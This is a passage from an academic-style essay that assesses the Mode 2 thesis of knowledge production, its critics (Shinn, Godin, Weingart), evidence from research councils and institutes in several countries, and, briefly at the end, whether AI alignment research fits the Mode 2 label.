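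Pestre's account has a weakness too. After any change, one can always find somebody powerful who gained from it, and many rich countries adopted similar research policies within a couple of decades. This could mean that their governments copied one another, or that they all faced the same pressures and had less choice than Pestre thinks. In Norway, the rules changed quickly while the economy didn't. Norwegian academics owned the inventions they made at work until 2003, when a new law gave most of the rights to their universities. Hans Hvide and Benjamin Jones later found that academics' rates of patenting and of founding companies had fallen by about half. The supply of researchers and the demand for their knowledge cannot have changed that much in so short a time. The case shows that political decisions can have large effects on commercial research, though not why the Norwegian parliament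 made this one.

### Telling the explanations apart

Many of the facts cited in this debate fit several of the accounts. Jung (2013), in *Überholte Kategorie, Fiktion oder unabänderliche Tatsache?*, observes that some scholars interpret the same evidence as science merging with its surroundings and others as a new form of connection between things that remain different. A professor who founds a company could illustrate either view. The publication counts are evidence against the replacement of universities, at least in the journals, but they can't distinguish among the rival accounts, which all predict that universities will survive.

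| Account | What drives the change | What happens to older institutions | Where the change should be greatest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 2 | A surplus of researchers meets a growing demand for knowledge | They lose their central place | Eventually in most fields |
| Politicised science (1997 version) | Politicians and scientists come to depend on each other | Disciplines survive, but experts lose authority | Environmental, risk and other policy-related research |
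| Triple helix | Universities, firms and governments negotiate | They keep their functions and take on new ones | Wherever all three interact closely |
| Coexisting research regimes | Policy favours one kind of research | All kinds survive, with changing fortunes | Wherever policy currently directs money |
| Political regimes of knowledge | Governments and firms change the rules of funding and ownership | They work under new rules | Wherever those rules changed |

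Comparing fields would be a good way to test Weingart's restriction. If toxicology has become much more like Mode 2 since 1970, while semiconductor physics and polymer chemistry have not, the cause is probably the link with public policy. If all three have changed about equally, Weingart's 1997 explanation is too narrow. The comparison would have to include joint research by companies and universities that doesn't involve regulators, because that is where his explanation and the triple helix differ most.

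Timing can help show whether the changes come from an impersonal trend or from political choice. When a government ends a programme that paid academics to work with outside partners, Gibbons and colleagues would expect most of the partnerships to continue because the demand for knowledge remains, while Shinn would expect many researchers to return to disciplinary work. Evidence from one country would not be conclusive, since partners might stay together out of habit or find money elsewhere, but a consistent pattern across several countries would be informative.

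Shinn and Pestre would both expect policy to matter, so telling their accounts apart requires looking at researchers whom a policy did not target. Suppose a country lets its universities patent inventions. If mathematicians and astronomers carry on as before while engineers find more industrial partners, the regimes are as autonomous as Shinn thinks. If laboratories with no industrial partners also start to delay their papers and restrict access to their data, the new rules have changed research generally, as Pestre would expect.

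It is easiest to see whether boundaries have dissolved when the criteria conflict. In the German biosafety case, one could examine applications that satisfied the panel with the old remit but failed on consumer protection. If the ministry refused them on consumer grounds and left the risk assessment alone, science and politics remained distinct even though they shared a commission. If the scientists on that panel began to find more risk in products the minister disliked, the boundary is much less solid than Weingart believes.

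## The charge that the thesis is advocacy

In the German biosafety case, the danger was that a ministry's preferences would affect what its scientists found. Some critics suspect that preferences shaped the Mode 2 thesis in a similar way. Godin and Trépanier call *The New Production of Knowledge* a normative text that presents knowledge as some people would like it to be, and Shinn thinks one can read it as the charter of a lobby. This complaint combines three charges:

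- Gibbons and colleagues mixed description with recommendation.
- They had careers in science policy, and so had a stake in what governments believed.
- Their description of the change helped to bring it about.

Each of these charges could be true without the others. Someone with nothing to gain can write a muddled book, and a disinterested forecast can be self-fulfilling. None of the charges would show that the thesis is false, although each might give readers a reason to trust it less.

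### Advice in the form of a forecast

Policy writing normally both describes and advises, which does no harm if readers can tell the two apart. Similarly, a patient can believe a doctor's report of high blood pressure and still refuse the tablets the doctor recommends.

Much of the 1994 book passes this test. The advice to governments comes mainly at the end of the introduction, under a heading about implications, and few readers would mistake it for a finding. Gibbons and colleagues also write that the norms of Mode 2 are neither superior nor inferior to those of Mode 1, and that not every institution has to adopt them. The physicist John Ziman, who had described some of the same trends, warned in *Nature* in 1996 that science might be losing its objectivity. Nowotny and colleagues cite his article for the complaint that their 1994 book legitimised malignant trends. Anyone who thinks the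 trends are malignant must also think they are real, so at least some readers could accept the description and reject the advice.

In other passages, description is harder to separate from advocacy. Just after declining to judge the trends, Gibbons and colleagues add that they occur most often at the frontier of research, among those regarded as leaders in their fields. Since about 5 per cent of scientists seem to make most of the advances, they argue, one probably ought not to ignore trends that involve the leaders. This is technically a description, but a vice-chancellor who wanted a leading university would take it as advice. The claim about leaders also needs evidence, and the introduction gives no figures for how many leading scientists worked in Mode 2.

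The vocabulary has a similar effect. "Socially accountable" is what philosophers call a thick term. Like "brave" and "cruel", it describes and evaluates at the same time. If the farmers near the polluted wells persuade the team to drop a line of research, one observer might call this accountability and another interference. Gibbons and colleagues mostly choose the approving word for Mode 2, but they call Mode 1 "hierarchical" and say it has tended to treat people who evade its controls harshly.

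The most serious confusion concerns inevitability. Gibbons and colleagues call the new system a fact of life and Mode 2 irreversible, and conclude that the problem is how to understand and manage it. If they are right, there is little point in asking whether to have Mode 2. But four pages later they write that governments can use policy to promote the opening of national institutions, in which case governments can presumably also slow the change down.

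One could reconcile these statements by distinguishing one country from all countries together. Sweden can't stop research in the rest of the world from spreading to new sites, but it can decide how far to open its own universities, so advice to adapt would make sense for Sweden. It would make less sense for a group of countries large enough to influence the trend, and Gibbons and colleagues wanted European governments to coordinate their policies through the European Union. The book therefore mixes description and advice in a misleading way here, because it presents as settled something that its most powerful readers could still partly decide.

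### What the authors had to gain

Shinn reads the book as a political platform and thinks its authors' careers support this reading. He notes that Gibbons advised many governments, Limoges had long been a senior official in Quebec's science administration, and Nowotny had run policy-focused institutes for advanced study in Budapest and Vienna. He finds the book tinged with political commitment and lacking in theory and data. In his view, its authors are working for a new order and trying to persuade others to do the same. He adds in a footnote that they have also done serious scholarship, such as Nowotny's book on time.

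A career in science policy provides relevant knowledge as well as a motive for advocacy. People who advise ministries will often notice a shift towards themed programmes and audits before historians do. It is also unclear which way the interests of Gibbons and his co-authors would have biased them. By 2003 Gibbons was secretary general of the Association of Commonwealth Universities, whose members can't have welcomed the suggestion that universities might become a small part of the knowledge-producing sector. Some of the other posts, such as Nowotny's on the European advisory board, came after the book and may have resulted from its success.

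The critics had interests as well. Shinn worked at the CNRS, which had much to lose if governments turned away from disciplinary research, and he was promoting research regimes as an alternative to the two modes. These interests are no reason to dismiss his objections, which anyone can check against the 1994 book.

An author's interests matter more when readers can't check a claim for themselves. Suppose that a reader initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that research is moving towards Mode 2. A disinterested expert would report such a trend 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. After hearing this expert report the trend, the reader should think it 90 per cent likely. An expert with a stake in the matter might report it 95 per cent of the time if it were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. The same report should then raise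 the reader's estimate only to

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.60 \times 0.5} \approx 0.61$$

The numbers are invented, but they show why having a stake in a claim weakens a person's testimony for it without counting against the claim. A stake matters much less when other people can reproduce the evidence. Hicks and Katz did their publication counts at the research unit that Gibbons had once directed, and nobody seems to think this makes their mixed results less reliable.

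The charge about careers therefore depends on whether the book's evidence is as thin as Shinn says. He sums up his complaint as "No questions, lots of answers". He says Gibbons and colleagues raised few questions about how science was changing, offered almost no concrete evidence for their answers, and gave sociologists and historians no way to test them. He adds that they did no empirical work afterwards to confirm their claims, and that hardly anyone else took up those claims apart from Waast and the group in Amsterdam.

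Shinn's more favourable view of the triple helix suggests that Mode 2's lack of evidence bothers him more than its politics. He says the triple helix's supporters also encourage businesspeople, university administrators and politicians to rethink their policies, and that NATO and the European Commission have been involved in the work. Yet he describes its supporters as a judicious team of experts, largely because they collect case studies. The distinction is reasonable, but it means involvement in policy can't be the main thing wrong with Mode 2.

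Vessuri (2000), writing about the thesis's relevance to developing countries, is kinder about the evidence, saying that the 1994 book rested on recent studies of science. Many such studies follow a single laboratory or controversy. They can show in detail how researchers work, but usually not whether more of them worked that way in 1990 than in 1950, as a claim about a trend requires. Even Hessels and van Lente, who thought the thesis had identified important trends, said these needed more empirical research. Gibbons, Limoges and Scott, who had co-written the book, eventually proposed an agenda 17 years after it appeared, when other people had already done much of the quantitative work. Their *Revisiting Mode 2 at Noors Slott* (2011) identified five areas for science policy researchers, including bibliometrics and the politics of innovation.

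### Who was citing the book

Shinn also tried to identify the audience for the thesis. His 98 citations came from the Social Science Citation Index, which records the references in social science journals. There were 8 in 1995, 16 in 1996, 15 in 1997, 30 in 1998 and 29 in the first half of 1999. They appeared in sociology, political science and psychology journals, and especially in education journals. More than 90 per cent of the audience was in richer countries, mainly in Western Europe and the United States.

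Shinn then searched the web and found about thirty pages that mentioned both Mode 2 and the new production of knowledge. Education was again the main subject, including the design of new universities and a "cyberuniversity", but one page announced a symposium on the psychoanalysis of organisations. Shinn concluded that people from many fields were taking up the term because it was popular, and wondered whether they shared any concepts or only a catchy phrase.

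For comparison, Shinn looked for references to six texts and two edited volumes about the triple helix and found only one, although the triple helix had by then led to three international conferences and a good deal of research. This led him to suggest that in the social sciences, frequent citation may be a better sign of evocative language and sweeping generalisation than of careful testing.

The search shows that interest was growing quickly, but it is weak evidence of advocacy. A citation index counts hostile references too, so the total probably includes some of the early criticisms by Weingart, Godin and Shinn himself. The many education journals are unsurprising, because the book has a chapter on mass higher education and Scott and Trow specialised in the subject. Shinn contrasts the 90 per cent with almost 65 per cent for the triple helix, but the two percentages measure different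 things, because he took the lower one from attendance at conferences, one of which was in Rio de Janeiro.

He calls Mode 2 a militant movement and says that several of its authors try to enrol recruits, but one of his own findings weakens that charge. He found that they played only a marginal part in the web pages about their thesis, while Leydesdorff seemed to be behind most of the pages about the triple helix. The phrase "Mode 2" was apparently spreading without much help from the people who had coined it.

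The thesis continued to spread. According to Hessels and van Lente, the book had 1,879 citations by June 2010 in Scopus, a larger index than the one Shinn used. His count of 98 isn't directly comparable, since the two databases cover different journals, but the increase must have been very large. *The Triple Helix and New Production of Knowledge: Prepackaged Thinking on Science and Technology*, the English version of Shinn's article, warns that both approaches could become fleeting fads. The Mode 2 thesis, at least, did last, but its popularity is little evidence of its accuracy, because most of the articles that cited it took it for granted.

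### Godin's argument about performative history

"Performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that saying "I promise" makes a promise rather than reporting one. *Performativity Untangled* warns that scholars have since used the word in many senses. *Performative Power in Science* gives a definition that suits this debate: a scientific prediction, model or explanation is performative when it alters the thing it represents or brings it about. The usual example is Robert Merton's bank, which fails because a prediction of its failure leads its customers to withdraw their money. *Performative Paternalism* lists several related terms for such effects, including "looping effect" and "reflexivity".

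Godin applied the idea to history in his 1998 article, which has the subtitle "The New New Atlantis?". Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, published in 1627, describes an imaginary island with a large research institution, and early supporters of the Royal Society treated it as a model for the real thing. Godin's argument about Mode 2 has four steps:

1. An author simplifies the past, so that research used to be autonomous, academic and divided into disciplines.
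2. The author announces that research is inevitably moving away from this.
3. Policy-makers who don't want to be left behind change how they fund and organise research.
4. People see the resulting changes and take them as confirmation that the author was right.

Godin's historical objections matter to this argument because the simplified past makes the change look larger. The claim that the change is inevitable gives policy-makers a reason to act quickly, even if they doubt that the change is good.

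The third step has some support. Godin and Trépanier say that these ideas reached governments with incredible speed, and that most science policies of the time drew on the book. But the book came out in 1994, too late to have started the process. The European Union's Framework programmes began in 1984. *Realising Our Potential*, the White Paper that Nowotny and colleagues cite as typical of the new thinking about research, came out in 1993. British researchers were also writing more papers with colleagues at other institutions well before 1994. At most, Gibbons and colleagues could have accelerated a change already under way and given officials a better vocabulary for defending it.

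Suppose a research council funds 1,000 projects, of which 300 have a partner outside the universities. An official reads *The New Production of Knowledge* and persuades the council to favour projects with partners. Three years later, 600 of the 1,000 projects it funds have one. In 100 of the additional 300, the partner helps to choose the problem and judge the results, but in the other 200 the partner only signs a letter of support and comes to one meeting.

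The annual report would show that the proportion of projects with partners had doubled, and supporters of the thesis might well cite it. But the book had no influence on the original 300 projects, and the forecast brought about what it predicted in only 100 others. In the remaining 200, it produced only the appearance of change. Nowotny and colleagues recognise a similar problem in Britain's Research Assessment Exercise. They observe that any system of measurement affects the behaviour it measures, and that some universities responded with cynical game-playing.

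A self-fulfilling forecast can still be true. Merton's bank did fail, and the 100 projects did become more like Mode 2. But the forecast would be wrong about the cause. Gibbons and colleagues explain Mode 2 by the supply of researchers and the demand for knowledge, whereas these projects changed because an official had read their book.

Showing that a description has had this effect requires comparing the world before and after people started using it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo did this for a formula that predicts the price of stock options. When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices fitted the formula rather badly. Traders then began to use it, and over the following years the fit became very good, until the crash of 1987 disrupted it. For Mode 2, one would need a similar record of how research was organised under funders that adopted the idea early,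 late or never. Without that record, Godin's four steps remain a plausible hypothesis.

Godin's argument also conflicts with his other criticisms. He holds that the practice of research hasn't fundamentally changed, but if the thesis had made itself true, practice would have changed. Austin allowed for performative statements that fail, as when someone with no authority tries to name a ship. The forecast that universities would become a small part of the sector seems to have failed in this way, at least in the journals, where their share of papers rose. Godin could reply that four years was too short a time, or that the thesis mainly changed what officials said. The second reply fits Canada's research councils, which, according to Godin and Trépanier, adopted the language of Mode 2 while their funding mostly stayed in Mode 1. But if that reply is right, the thesis has changed how people talk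 about research much more than it has changed research itself.

Performative effects aren't necessarily bad either. *Performative Power in Science* is mainly concerned about power that doesn't match people's epistemic credentials, and suggests that more performative effects might sometimes be the remedy. Hessels and van Lente compared Mode 2 with seven other diagnoses of how science was changing. If ministries had read several of these diagnoses, they would have found it harder to treat any one as inevitable.

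### Whether an essay needs evidence

Nowotny and colleagues answered the complaint about evidence by saying that both books were reflective essays, not empirical studies. They wanted to invent a new language for research as much as to analyse trends. In the longer version of their article, they called the criticisms about evidence and legitimising bad trends "less well-founded", and repeated that neither book was meant as a thoroughly researched empirical study.

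They already used this description in the introduction to the 1994 book, which they call an essay, so they did not invent it later. It is a fair answer to anyone who expected a survey of laboratories, because an essay can suggest a pattern and leave other people to find out how common it is.

But the same introduction states that there is sufficient empirical evidence of a distinct set of practices, and that Mode 2 is irreversible. These are factual claims, and they need the same support in an essay as anywhere else. The reply explains why Gibbons and colleagues didn't collect the evidence, but it doesn't show that they had enough. The aim of inventing a language doesn't help much either. A vocabulary can be useful without being true or false, but then it can't be irreversible, and it gives governments no reason to reorganise their universities.

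The amount of evidence needed also depends on what readers are being asked to do. A few well-chosen examples would be enough to suggest that a pattern may be worth looking for. It takes much more evidence to claim that national institutions need to change and that governments will suffer if they don't manage this, because a government that follows the advice may damage departments that took decades to build. Gibbons and colleagues said something close to both, and the defence that they were writing an essay justifies only the suggestion about a pattern.

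Nowotny and colleagues also wrote that Mode 2 is "not only a concept" but "also a project". In context, they meant something slightly different from advocacy, though the phrase sounds like a confession of it. Nurse researchers had used the idea to make themselves less subordinate to medical research, and global accountancy firms had built new centres for business knowledge around it. Nowotny and colleagues felt they could hardly object, because their thesis about knowledge spreading through society was itself spreading in that way. They therefore described the project as an example of what it was trying to describe.

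This is very close to the last step in Godin's argument. If every use of the term counts as an example of Mode 2, the thesis gains support whenever it becomes more popular. A nurse who mentions Mode 2 in a grant application shows that the term is useful for winning grants. To learn whether nursing research has changed, one would have to compare who chooses its questions and who judges its answers now with who did so before 1994.

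Nowotny and colleagues also argued that the people with most to gain, including politicians, civil servants, management researchers and staff at newer universities, had welcomed the book most warmly, while researchers in established disciplines, who had most to lose, were the most sceptical. They compared this to the response to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which appealed much more to social scientists than to physicists.

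This plausibly explains who liked the book, but it has the same limits as Shinn's remarks about the authors' careers. A physics professor may dislike the thesis because it threatens the department's budget and still be right that the evidence is poor. The explanation also weakens one of the authors' own points, that the thesis struck a chord of recognition among researchers and policy-makers, which might suggest that it described something real. If those who welcomed it were mostly those who stood to benefit, their recognition is weaker evidence.

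But Shinn is probably wrong about what the authors were promoting. He detects a muted enthusiasm for globalisation and thinks that both books put the demands of business first. Yet in 2003 Nowotny and colleagues warned that aligning public research policy with market priorities was likely to reduce diversity and creativity. They also worried that commercial secrecy would make it harder for other scientists to refute a result. They consistently favoured letting more people take part in research. In *Science's New Social Contract with Society*, Gibbons (1999) argued openly in *Nature* that a new contract must make knowledge socially robust and its production transparent and participative.

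People can argue for or against this proposal without settling whether Mode 2 is new or irreversible. The residents of the town with polluted wells have a good claim to be consulted because they drink the water, and they would have that claim even if every other research project in the country were Mode 1.

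## What happened when policy asked for Mode 2 research

South African policy-makers took up the Mode 2 thesis almost as soon as it appeared. The country held its first democratic election in April 1994, the year *The New Production of Knowledge* introduced the thesis, and the new government inherited universities that apartheid had divided by race. It appointed a National Commission on Higher Education to redesign the system. Ravjee's *Neither ivory towers nor corporate universities* traces Mode 2 from papers that researchers wrote for the commission in 1995 to its report of 1996, two further policy papers that year, and the White Paper on higher education of 1997.

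This makes South Africa a good place to test Godin's argument that the thesis helped bring about the change it announced. People who had read the book were helping to design a new system there, whereas governments in Britain and Canada were already pushing universities towards users and industry before the book was published.

The main idea the commission took from the thesis was that universities should be more open. It recommended moving from closed systems of knowledge, in which disciplines and their senior members decide what counts, to open ones in which outside interests also have a say. It wanted universities to respond more to society and form more partnerships.

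People with very different politics could support this. Andre Kraak, who co-wrote one of the papers for the commission, saw Mode 2 as a move from elitist to more democratic forms of knowledge. Jonathan Jansen, a critic, thought that talk of knowledge as a commercial product distracted from the curriculum and from the colonial cultures that universities had inherited. Ravjee concludes that South Africans were reading the thesis in two ways, as an argument for the market and as an argument for social relevance. Both readings favor opening universities to outside groups, but they differ on which groups. A university could partner with a mining company or with the residents of the township next to the mine, and either would satisfy a policy that called for partnerships.

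Ravjee thinks the 1994 book supports the market reading much better, because it discusses commercial demand at length and demand from civil society only briefly. Gibbons and colleagues also predicted that rich countries would get a disproportionate share of Mode 2's economic benefits (p. 166), which made the book an awkward source for a government that wanted to reduce inequality. Ravjee complains that South Africans hardly discussed whether the book applied to their country.

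Johann Mouton and Ahmed Bawa thought Mode 2 might be a useful idea but asked for evidence of whether the changes were happening in South Africa. Others increasingly treated it as a model to follow, and Ravjee suggests that talks by Gibbons and Scott to South African audiences may have encouraged this. By 1999 the idea had appeared in research-policy documents written for individual universities, including the University of the North.

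It is harder to find out whether research changed. Ravjee lists new partnerships with industry, intellectual property offices, mergers, more contract staff and the outsourcing of non-core functions. Ravjee also mentions a study by Franco Barchiesi that criticised the University of the Witwatersrand's reform plan as corporate management. Most of these changes are weak evidence about Mode 2, because universities in many countries were making similar ones to save money, and outsourcing services such as cleaning doesn't affect how researchers choose problems.

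Glenda Kruss of South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council later studied universities' partnerships with industry in biotechnology, information technology and new materials, fields where Mode 2 ought to have done well. She found mostly consultancies and contracts, and few of the research networks that policy-makers had hoped for. Government funding also favoured Mode 1. Since the 1980s the government had paid universities a subsidy for articles in approved journals, and it kept this subsidy in the new funding formula it introduced in 2004. A lecturer who spent a year helping residents measure the dust from a mine dump would earn the university nothing from the subsidy unless the work led to an article.

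### What the funding councils paid for

Godin, Trépanier and Albert (2000), in *Des organismes sous tension*, looked for a similar gap between what research councils said and what they funded. They began with the strategic plans that 16 councils in Canada, the United States, Britain, Denmark and Norway published between 1992 and 1998. They sorted each plan's statements into four levels: the challenges the council faced, its mission, its objectives and the programmes it ran. A second researcher repeated the sorting, and all three discussed the difficult cases.

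The councils used the language of Mode 2 most in the most general parts of their plans, and less as the plans became more concrete. Eleven of the 16 made it an objective to get society to use more of the knowledge they paid for, but hardly any had a programme specifically for transferring or commercialising it. Most still relied on peer review, and only three were revising the criteria they gave their reviewers. Interdisciplinary research was an exception, as more councils had a programme for it (eight) than made it an objective (three).

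British and Danish councils had gone furthest. The British councils planned to spend 70 per cent of their budgets on themes from a national technology forecasting exercise. Users of research took part in that exercise and sat on the committees that assessed proposals. Denmark had abolished grants to individuals. These changes substantially altered who chose problems and judged proposals, so the Canadian results below may not apply to other countries.

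Godin and colleagues classified every research programme of Canada's three federal councils and three Quebec councils as funding either free or directed research. Directed programmes set a theme, favoured certain disciplines or required some relevance to industry. They also separated individual from collaborative research. The table shows the results as shares of the six councils' combined research budgets. The last row is an estimate based on their figures, which include no comparable figure for 1993.

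| Share of research budgets | 1983 | 1993 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed research | 23.5% | 30.0% | 28.5% |
| Collaborative research | 25.2% | 26.7% | 27.5% |
| Collaboration involving partners outside universities | under 1% | – | about 14% |

Godin and colleagues conclude that the councils had adopted the language of Mode 2 but still spent most of their money on Mode 1 research. The first two rows support this conclusion. Directed research never reached a third of the total, and programmes relevant to industry, which the plans emphasised heavily, received only about 3 per cent of the money in 1997.

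The last row is less favourable to their conclusion. In 1983 almost none of the money for collaboration went to programmes that involved partners outside the universities, but in 1997 about half of it did. The overall share of collaborative research rose only slightly, though this rise may be an underestimate. The 1983 figures count 86 per cent of the social science council's spending as collaborative, compared with 22 per cent in 1993, which looks like an error.

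The distinction between free and directed research is also only a rough proxy for the two modes. A programme that favours one discipline counts as directed, though it is hardly Mode 2. The hydrologist in the town with polluted wells could choose to use a free grant to work with farmers. The classification does measure fairly well how much the councils pushed researchers in some direction.

The dates matter most for Godin's argument about performative history, because the share of directed research rose in the decade before the book appeared and fell slightly afterwards. The book therefore can't have caused the rise, and there is no sign that it caused another by 1997. Three years is a short time for a council that has already committed much of its budget, so a delayed effect remains possible.

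Godin and colleagues attribute the gap to the councils' position between politicians and scientists. Governments can influence how a council describes its mission, but academics sit on its committees, assess the proposals, and still have a decisive influence on what it funds. This explanation is plausible, but it limits what the study can show about universities in general. If academics have more power in the councils than elsewhere, Mode 1 should survive longest there. Godin and colleagues suspect that direct government programmes, tax credits that require an industrial partner, and new bodies such as the Canada Foundation for Innovation changed research more.

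Publication counts fit this suspicion to some extent. Godin and colleagues explain in their study of Canadian papers that in 1987 the Canadian government linked some council funding to projects that industry helped pay for. The proportion of university papers with an industrial co-author rose from 1.4 per cent in 1980 to 1.8 per cent in 1985, 2.6 per cent in 1990 and 3.5 per cent in 1998. It grew twice as much in the second half of the 1980s as in the first, possibly because of the policy. But the rise had started earlier, and even in 1998 more than 96 per cent of university papers had no author from industry.

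### How researchers responded

Budgets show what funders encouraged, but researchers can respond to encouragement differently. Shinn (2000), in *Axes thématiques et marchés de diffusion*, examined French science between 1975 and 1999 by comparing changes in the work of CNRS researchers with the government's statements of science policy. According to Godin and Trépanier, he found that the researchers had adopted many sharply different strategies. He based his research regimes on this finding, which is also a reason for caution in studying the effects of policy. If one laboratory looks for an industrial partner while another carries on as before, neither the policy document nor an average of the two laboratories describes either one very well.

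Researchers at the CNRS mostly have permanent posts, so they can ignore a minister without losing their jobs. Young academics without tenure are more vulnerable to such pressure, and Albert and Bernard (2000), in *Faire utile ou faire savant?*, studied them in the sociology departments of the University of Montreal and the University of Quebec at Montreal. They compared six professors who had obtained tenure between 1974 and 1983 with ten who had obtained it, or were seeking it, between 1989 and 1998. They used each professor's CV to count what he or she had produced by that time, separating work for other academics, such as articles in refereed journals, from work for outsiders, such as reports for governments and unions. They also interviewed the professors about what their colleagues valued.

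Albert and Bernard found that the second group did relatively less work for outsiders, the opposite of what we would expect if policy had been pulling sociology towards Mode 2. In the earlier period, one professor in Montreal got tenure with a single refereed article, a book and more than 24 political publications. By the 1990s, peers expected refereed articles and competitive grants. One professor remembered working 80 hours a week and applying for perhaps eight grants in a year to get four. Another recalled that colleagues had once looked down on grant-winners as busybodies, but that grants now brought prestige.

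Albert and Bernard attribute the change to competition for a shrinking number of posts. This is awkward for the Mode 2 thesis, in which tight public funding is one reason universities turn to outside partners. Here, scarcity seems to have strengthened peer judgement, because departments needed some way to choose among many candidates for few posts.

The sample is small, and Albert and Bernard did not intend it to represent other disciplines. Using CVs from the time of tenure may also exaggerate the trend, because candidates have to impress other academics and Mode 1 work probably makes up a larger share of their CVs then than it will ten years later. In a parallel study, Albert and Bernard found that economists typically wrote for their peers first and for outsiders later in their careers, and some of the sociologists may have done the same. The low standards of the 1970s were also partly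 accidental, since the University of Quebec at Montreal opened in 1969, when few people in the province had a doctorate in sociology.

Albert and Bernard report that most of the professors still did research for outsiders as well as for other academics, and the mixture is clearest in nine of the 16 CVs. Many saw no firm boundary between the two and thought that their research should also help disadvantaged groups in public debates. The departments also disagreed about what counted as good work. Some professors thought that only refereed articles conferred legitimacy, while others gave credit for books, chapters or research reports. The criteria were arguably mixed, but because specialists disagreed, not because unions or ministries had gained a vote on tenure.

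The last of these studies, Dalpé and Ippersiel's *Réseautage et relations avec l'industrie dans les nouveaux matériaux et l'optique* (2000), concerns fields that should have suited Mode 2 much better. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Canadian government set up programmes to bring academics working on new materials and optics together with companies. Godin and Trépanier report that Mode 1 practices continued alongside Mode 2 ones, although the thesis implies that Mode 2 should have strongly predominated in such a setting.

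This is evidence against the claim that Mode 2 has generally replaced Mode 1, because replacement should have gone furthest in a field with industrial customers and programmes designed to attract them. It fits the milder claim that Mode 2 supplements Mode 1, which is close to Godin and Trépanier's conclusion. They think recent changes have added a dimension to universities' work, and that researchers combine applied with basic work instead of giving one up for the other.

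### Institutes set up for Mode 2

A government or university can also create organisations for Mode 2 research. Jacob studied 12 such institutes within Swedish and British universities, using interviews and the institutes' web pages. To protect the people involved, Jacob merged the 12 into two composite cases but took the management problems directly from real cases.

The first composite is a small institute for science policy and evaluation. It ran entirely on project money, although the university waived charges for offices and telephones for the first two years. Its contracts lasted from three months to a year, even when the project was longer. The second is a four-year programme of research and doctoral education in management, funded by a research council and several companies. Its students worked for companies while doing their doctorates part-time, and its staff had contracts of six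 months to a year.

Neither institute could rely on the established routines of a department. In the second, the two directors wanted a more coherent set of projects and made a recent doctoral graduate the office manager, without telling anyone what the job involved. He had business cards printed with the title "research manager" and called meetings to plan the group's work. His colleagues came to him to complain about broken doors but continued to discuss new projects with the directors, who kept the financial information to themselves. He was soon spending his time on administration and losing his standing as a researcher. The quarrel grew, and two members of the research team left.

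Much of this was just bad management, as Jacob acknowledges. But the directors had also said they wanted to get rid of academic hierarchy, while their staff still judged a research leader by academic experience. People may go on caring about the old values after their institute announces new ones, particularly if they will soon need jobs elsewhere.

One project leader at the first institute had such a poor reputation that nobody at his level would work with him. Other academics advised their former students not to take jobs on his projects. After two years, the project had gone through four research assistants and was behind schedule, and the institute's reputation was at risk. The client presumably cared more about the results than about his standing among academics, but the institute couldn't produce those results without people who had trained in university departments and still depended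 on them for their careers.

Jacob describes Mode 2 as "still parasitic on Mode 1" for its values, careers and criteria. A researcher on a six-month contract has to satisfy the client and also publish something that will impress the next employer. So universities had not begun to organise careers around Mode 2 in these institutes. The institutes also had to find new projects every year, whereas the Connaught Laboratories had earned an income from their own products.

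Jacob argues that researchers who depend entirely on outside money have to look for clients, design projects to appeal to them, and sometimes create a market for knowledge that nobody had asked for. If researchers create some of the demand to pay their own salaries, the growth of such projects is weaker evidence of the growing demand that is supposed to explain Mode 2.

Jacob's results apply to one kind of organisation. The study left out industrial laboratories and free-standing public institutes, many of which have guaranteed funding and staff with settled careers outside the university. Mode 2 may work better there. Readers also can't tell from the composites how many of the 12 institutes had each problem. But the composites do show that a short-term grant can create a Mode 2 organisation without the conditions it needs to last.

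A later British programme had more money and ran into similar difficulties. In 2002 the government set up six Genetics Knowledge Parks, with about £15 million over five years, to help turn discoveries in genetics into better health care. Each was supposed to bring together scientists, doctors, companies and people who worked on the ethical and social questions. Five years was long by the standards of Jacob's institutes, but short for a geneticist deciding whether to leave a conventional career. In a 2010 study of the parks, Jacky Swan and colleagues described a clash between the Mode 2 approach that policy-makers wanted and the established practices of the people who had to carry it out. The government did not renew the programme, although the Cambridge park led to an independent foundation that continued to work on genetics and public health.

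### Whether the thesis made itself true

South Africa provides good evidence that the thesis influenced policy, or at least the wording of policy, but much less evidence that research there became more like Mode 2 as a result.

Canada, Sweden and Britain provide better evidence that policy can affect research. Canadian councils put much more money into work with outside partners, and Jacob's institutes existed largely because of tied funding and universities' own policies. But most of these policies began before 1994 or had other causes, and no case clearly shows the thesis changing a policy that then changed research.

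The cases therefore give only modest support to the idea that the thesis was self-fulfilling. They more strongly support the view that it changed how officials and universities described research. Even a change in description can have consequences, because once a council has promised to serve users, a minister can ask why it still spends most of its money on free research. Arie Rip, writing about South Africa, thought research was becoming more varied. He worried that calling all of the new forms Mode 2 might narrow that variety by making them look like one thing.

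The consequences may differ in countries with less money and fewer established laboratories. In *Mode 2 or the Emblematic Disestablishment of Science*, Vessuri (2000) discusses the thesis from Latin America. She accepts that it describes real changes but doubts that poor countries can develop by joining the new networks, any more than they could by copying Western universities. Companies run much of the existing network, and a country gets access through the connections and assets it already has. A university without such connections and assets may be able to join only as a customer.

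Vessuri also notices that the forecast became more optimistic as it moved closer to policy. The 1994 book ended by predicting that rich countries would take most of the benefits. Gibbons later wrote a paper for a UNESCO conference in 1998, with support from the World Bank. One section, supplied by one of the bank's education specialists, presented thinking in terms of Mode 2 as an opportunity to improve development aid.

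Meanwhile, according to Vessuri, universities from richer countries were selling ready-made courses, consultancy and research "solutions" in Latin America, and many local institutions were becoming their branches or affiliates. Vessuri gives no figures, so it is unclear how common this was. If it was common, governments that opened their universities hoping to join the new system may have helped bring about the gloomier outcome forecast in 1994.

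## How far AI alignment research has the five attributes

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers, users or society intend. Companies that build the most capable systems do much of it, alongside non-profits, universities and a few government institutes.

AI alignment research sounds like the kind of research Gibbons and colleagues had in mind, because it deals with a problem somebody needs solved and involves several kinds of organisation. But explicit uses of the Mode 2 label for alignment appear to be rare. The closest studies apply it to AI research more generally.

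### Two tests on AI research

In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) asked whether academics in AI have adopted the habits of the companies that now dominate the field. If they had, Houssard reasoned, this would be strong evidence for a single Mode 2 system. The study covers 9,253 papers on natural language processing, computer vision, classifiers and expert systems, taken from Papers with Code, a website that linked AI papers to their code. Academic teams wrote about 79.5 per cent of the papers, mixed teams 15.5 per cent and companies alone 5.1 per cent.

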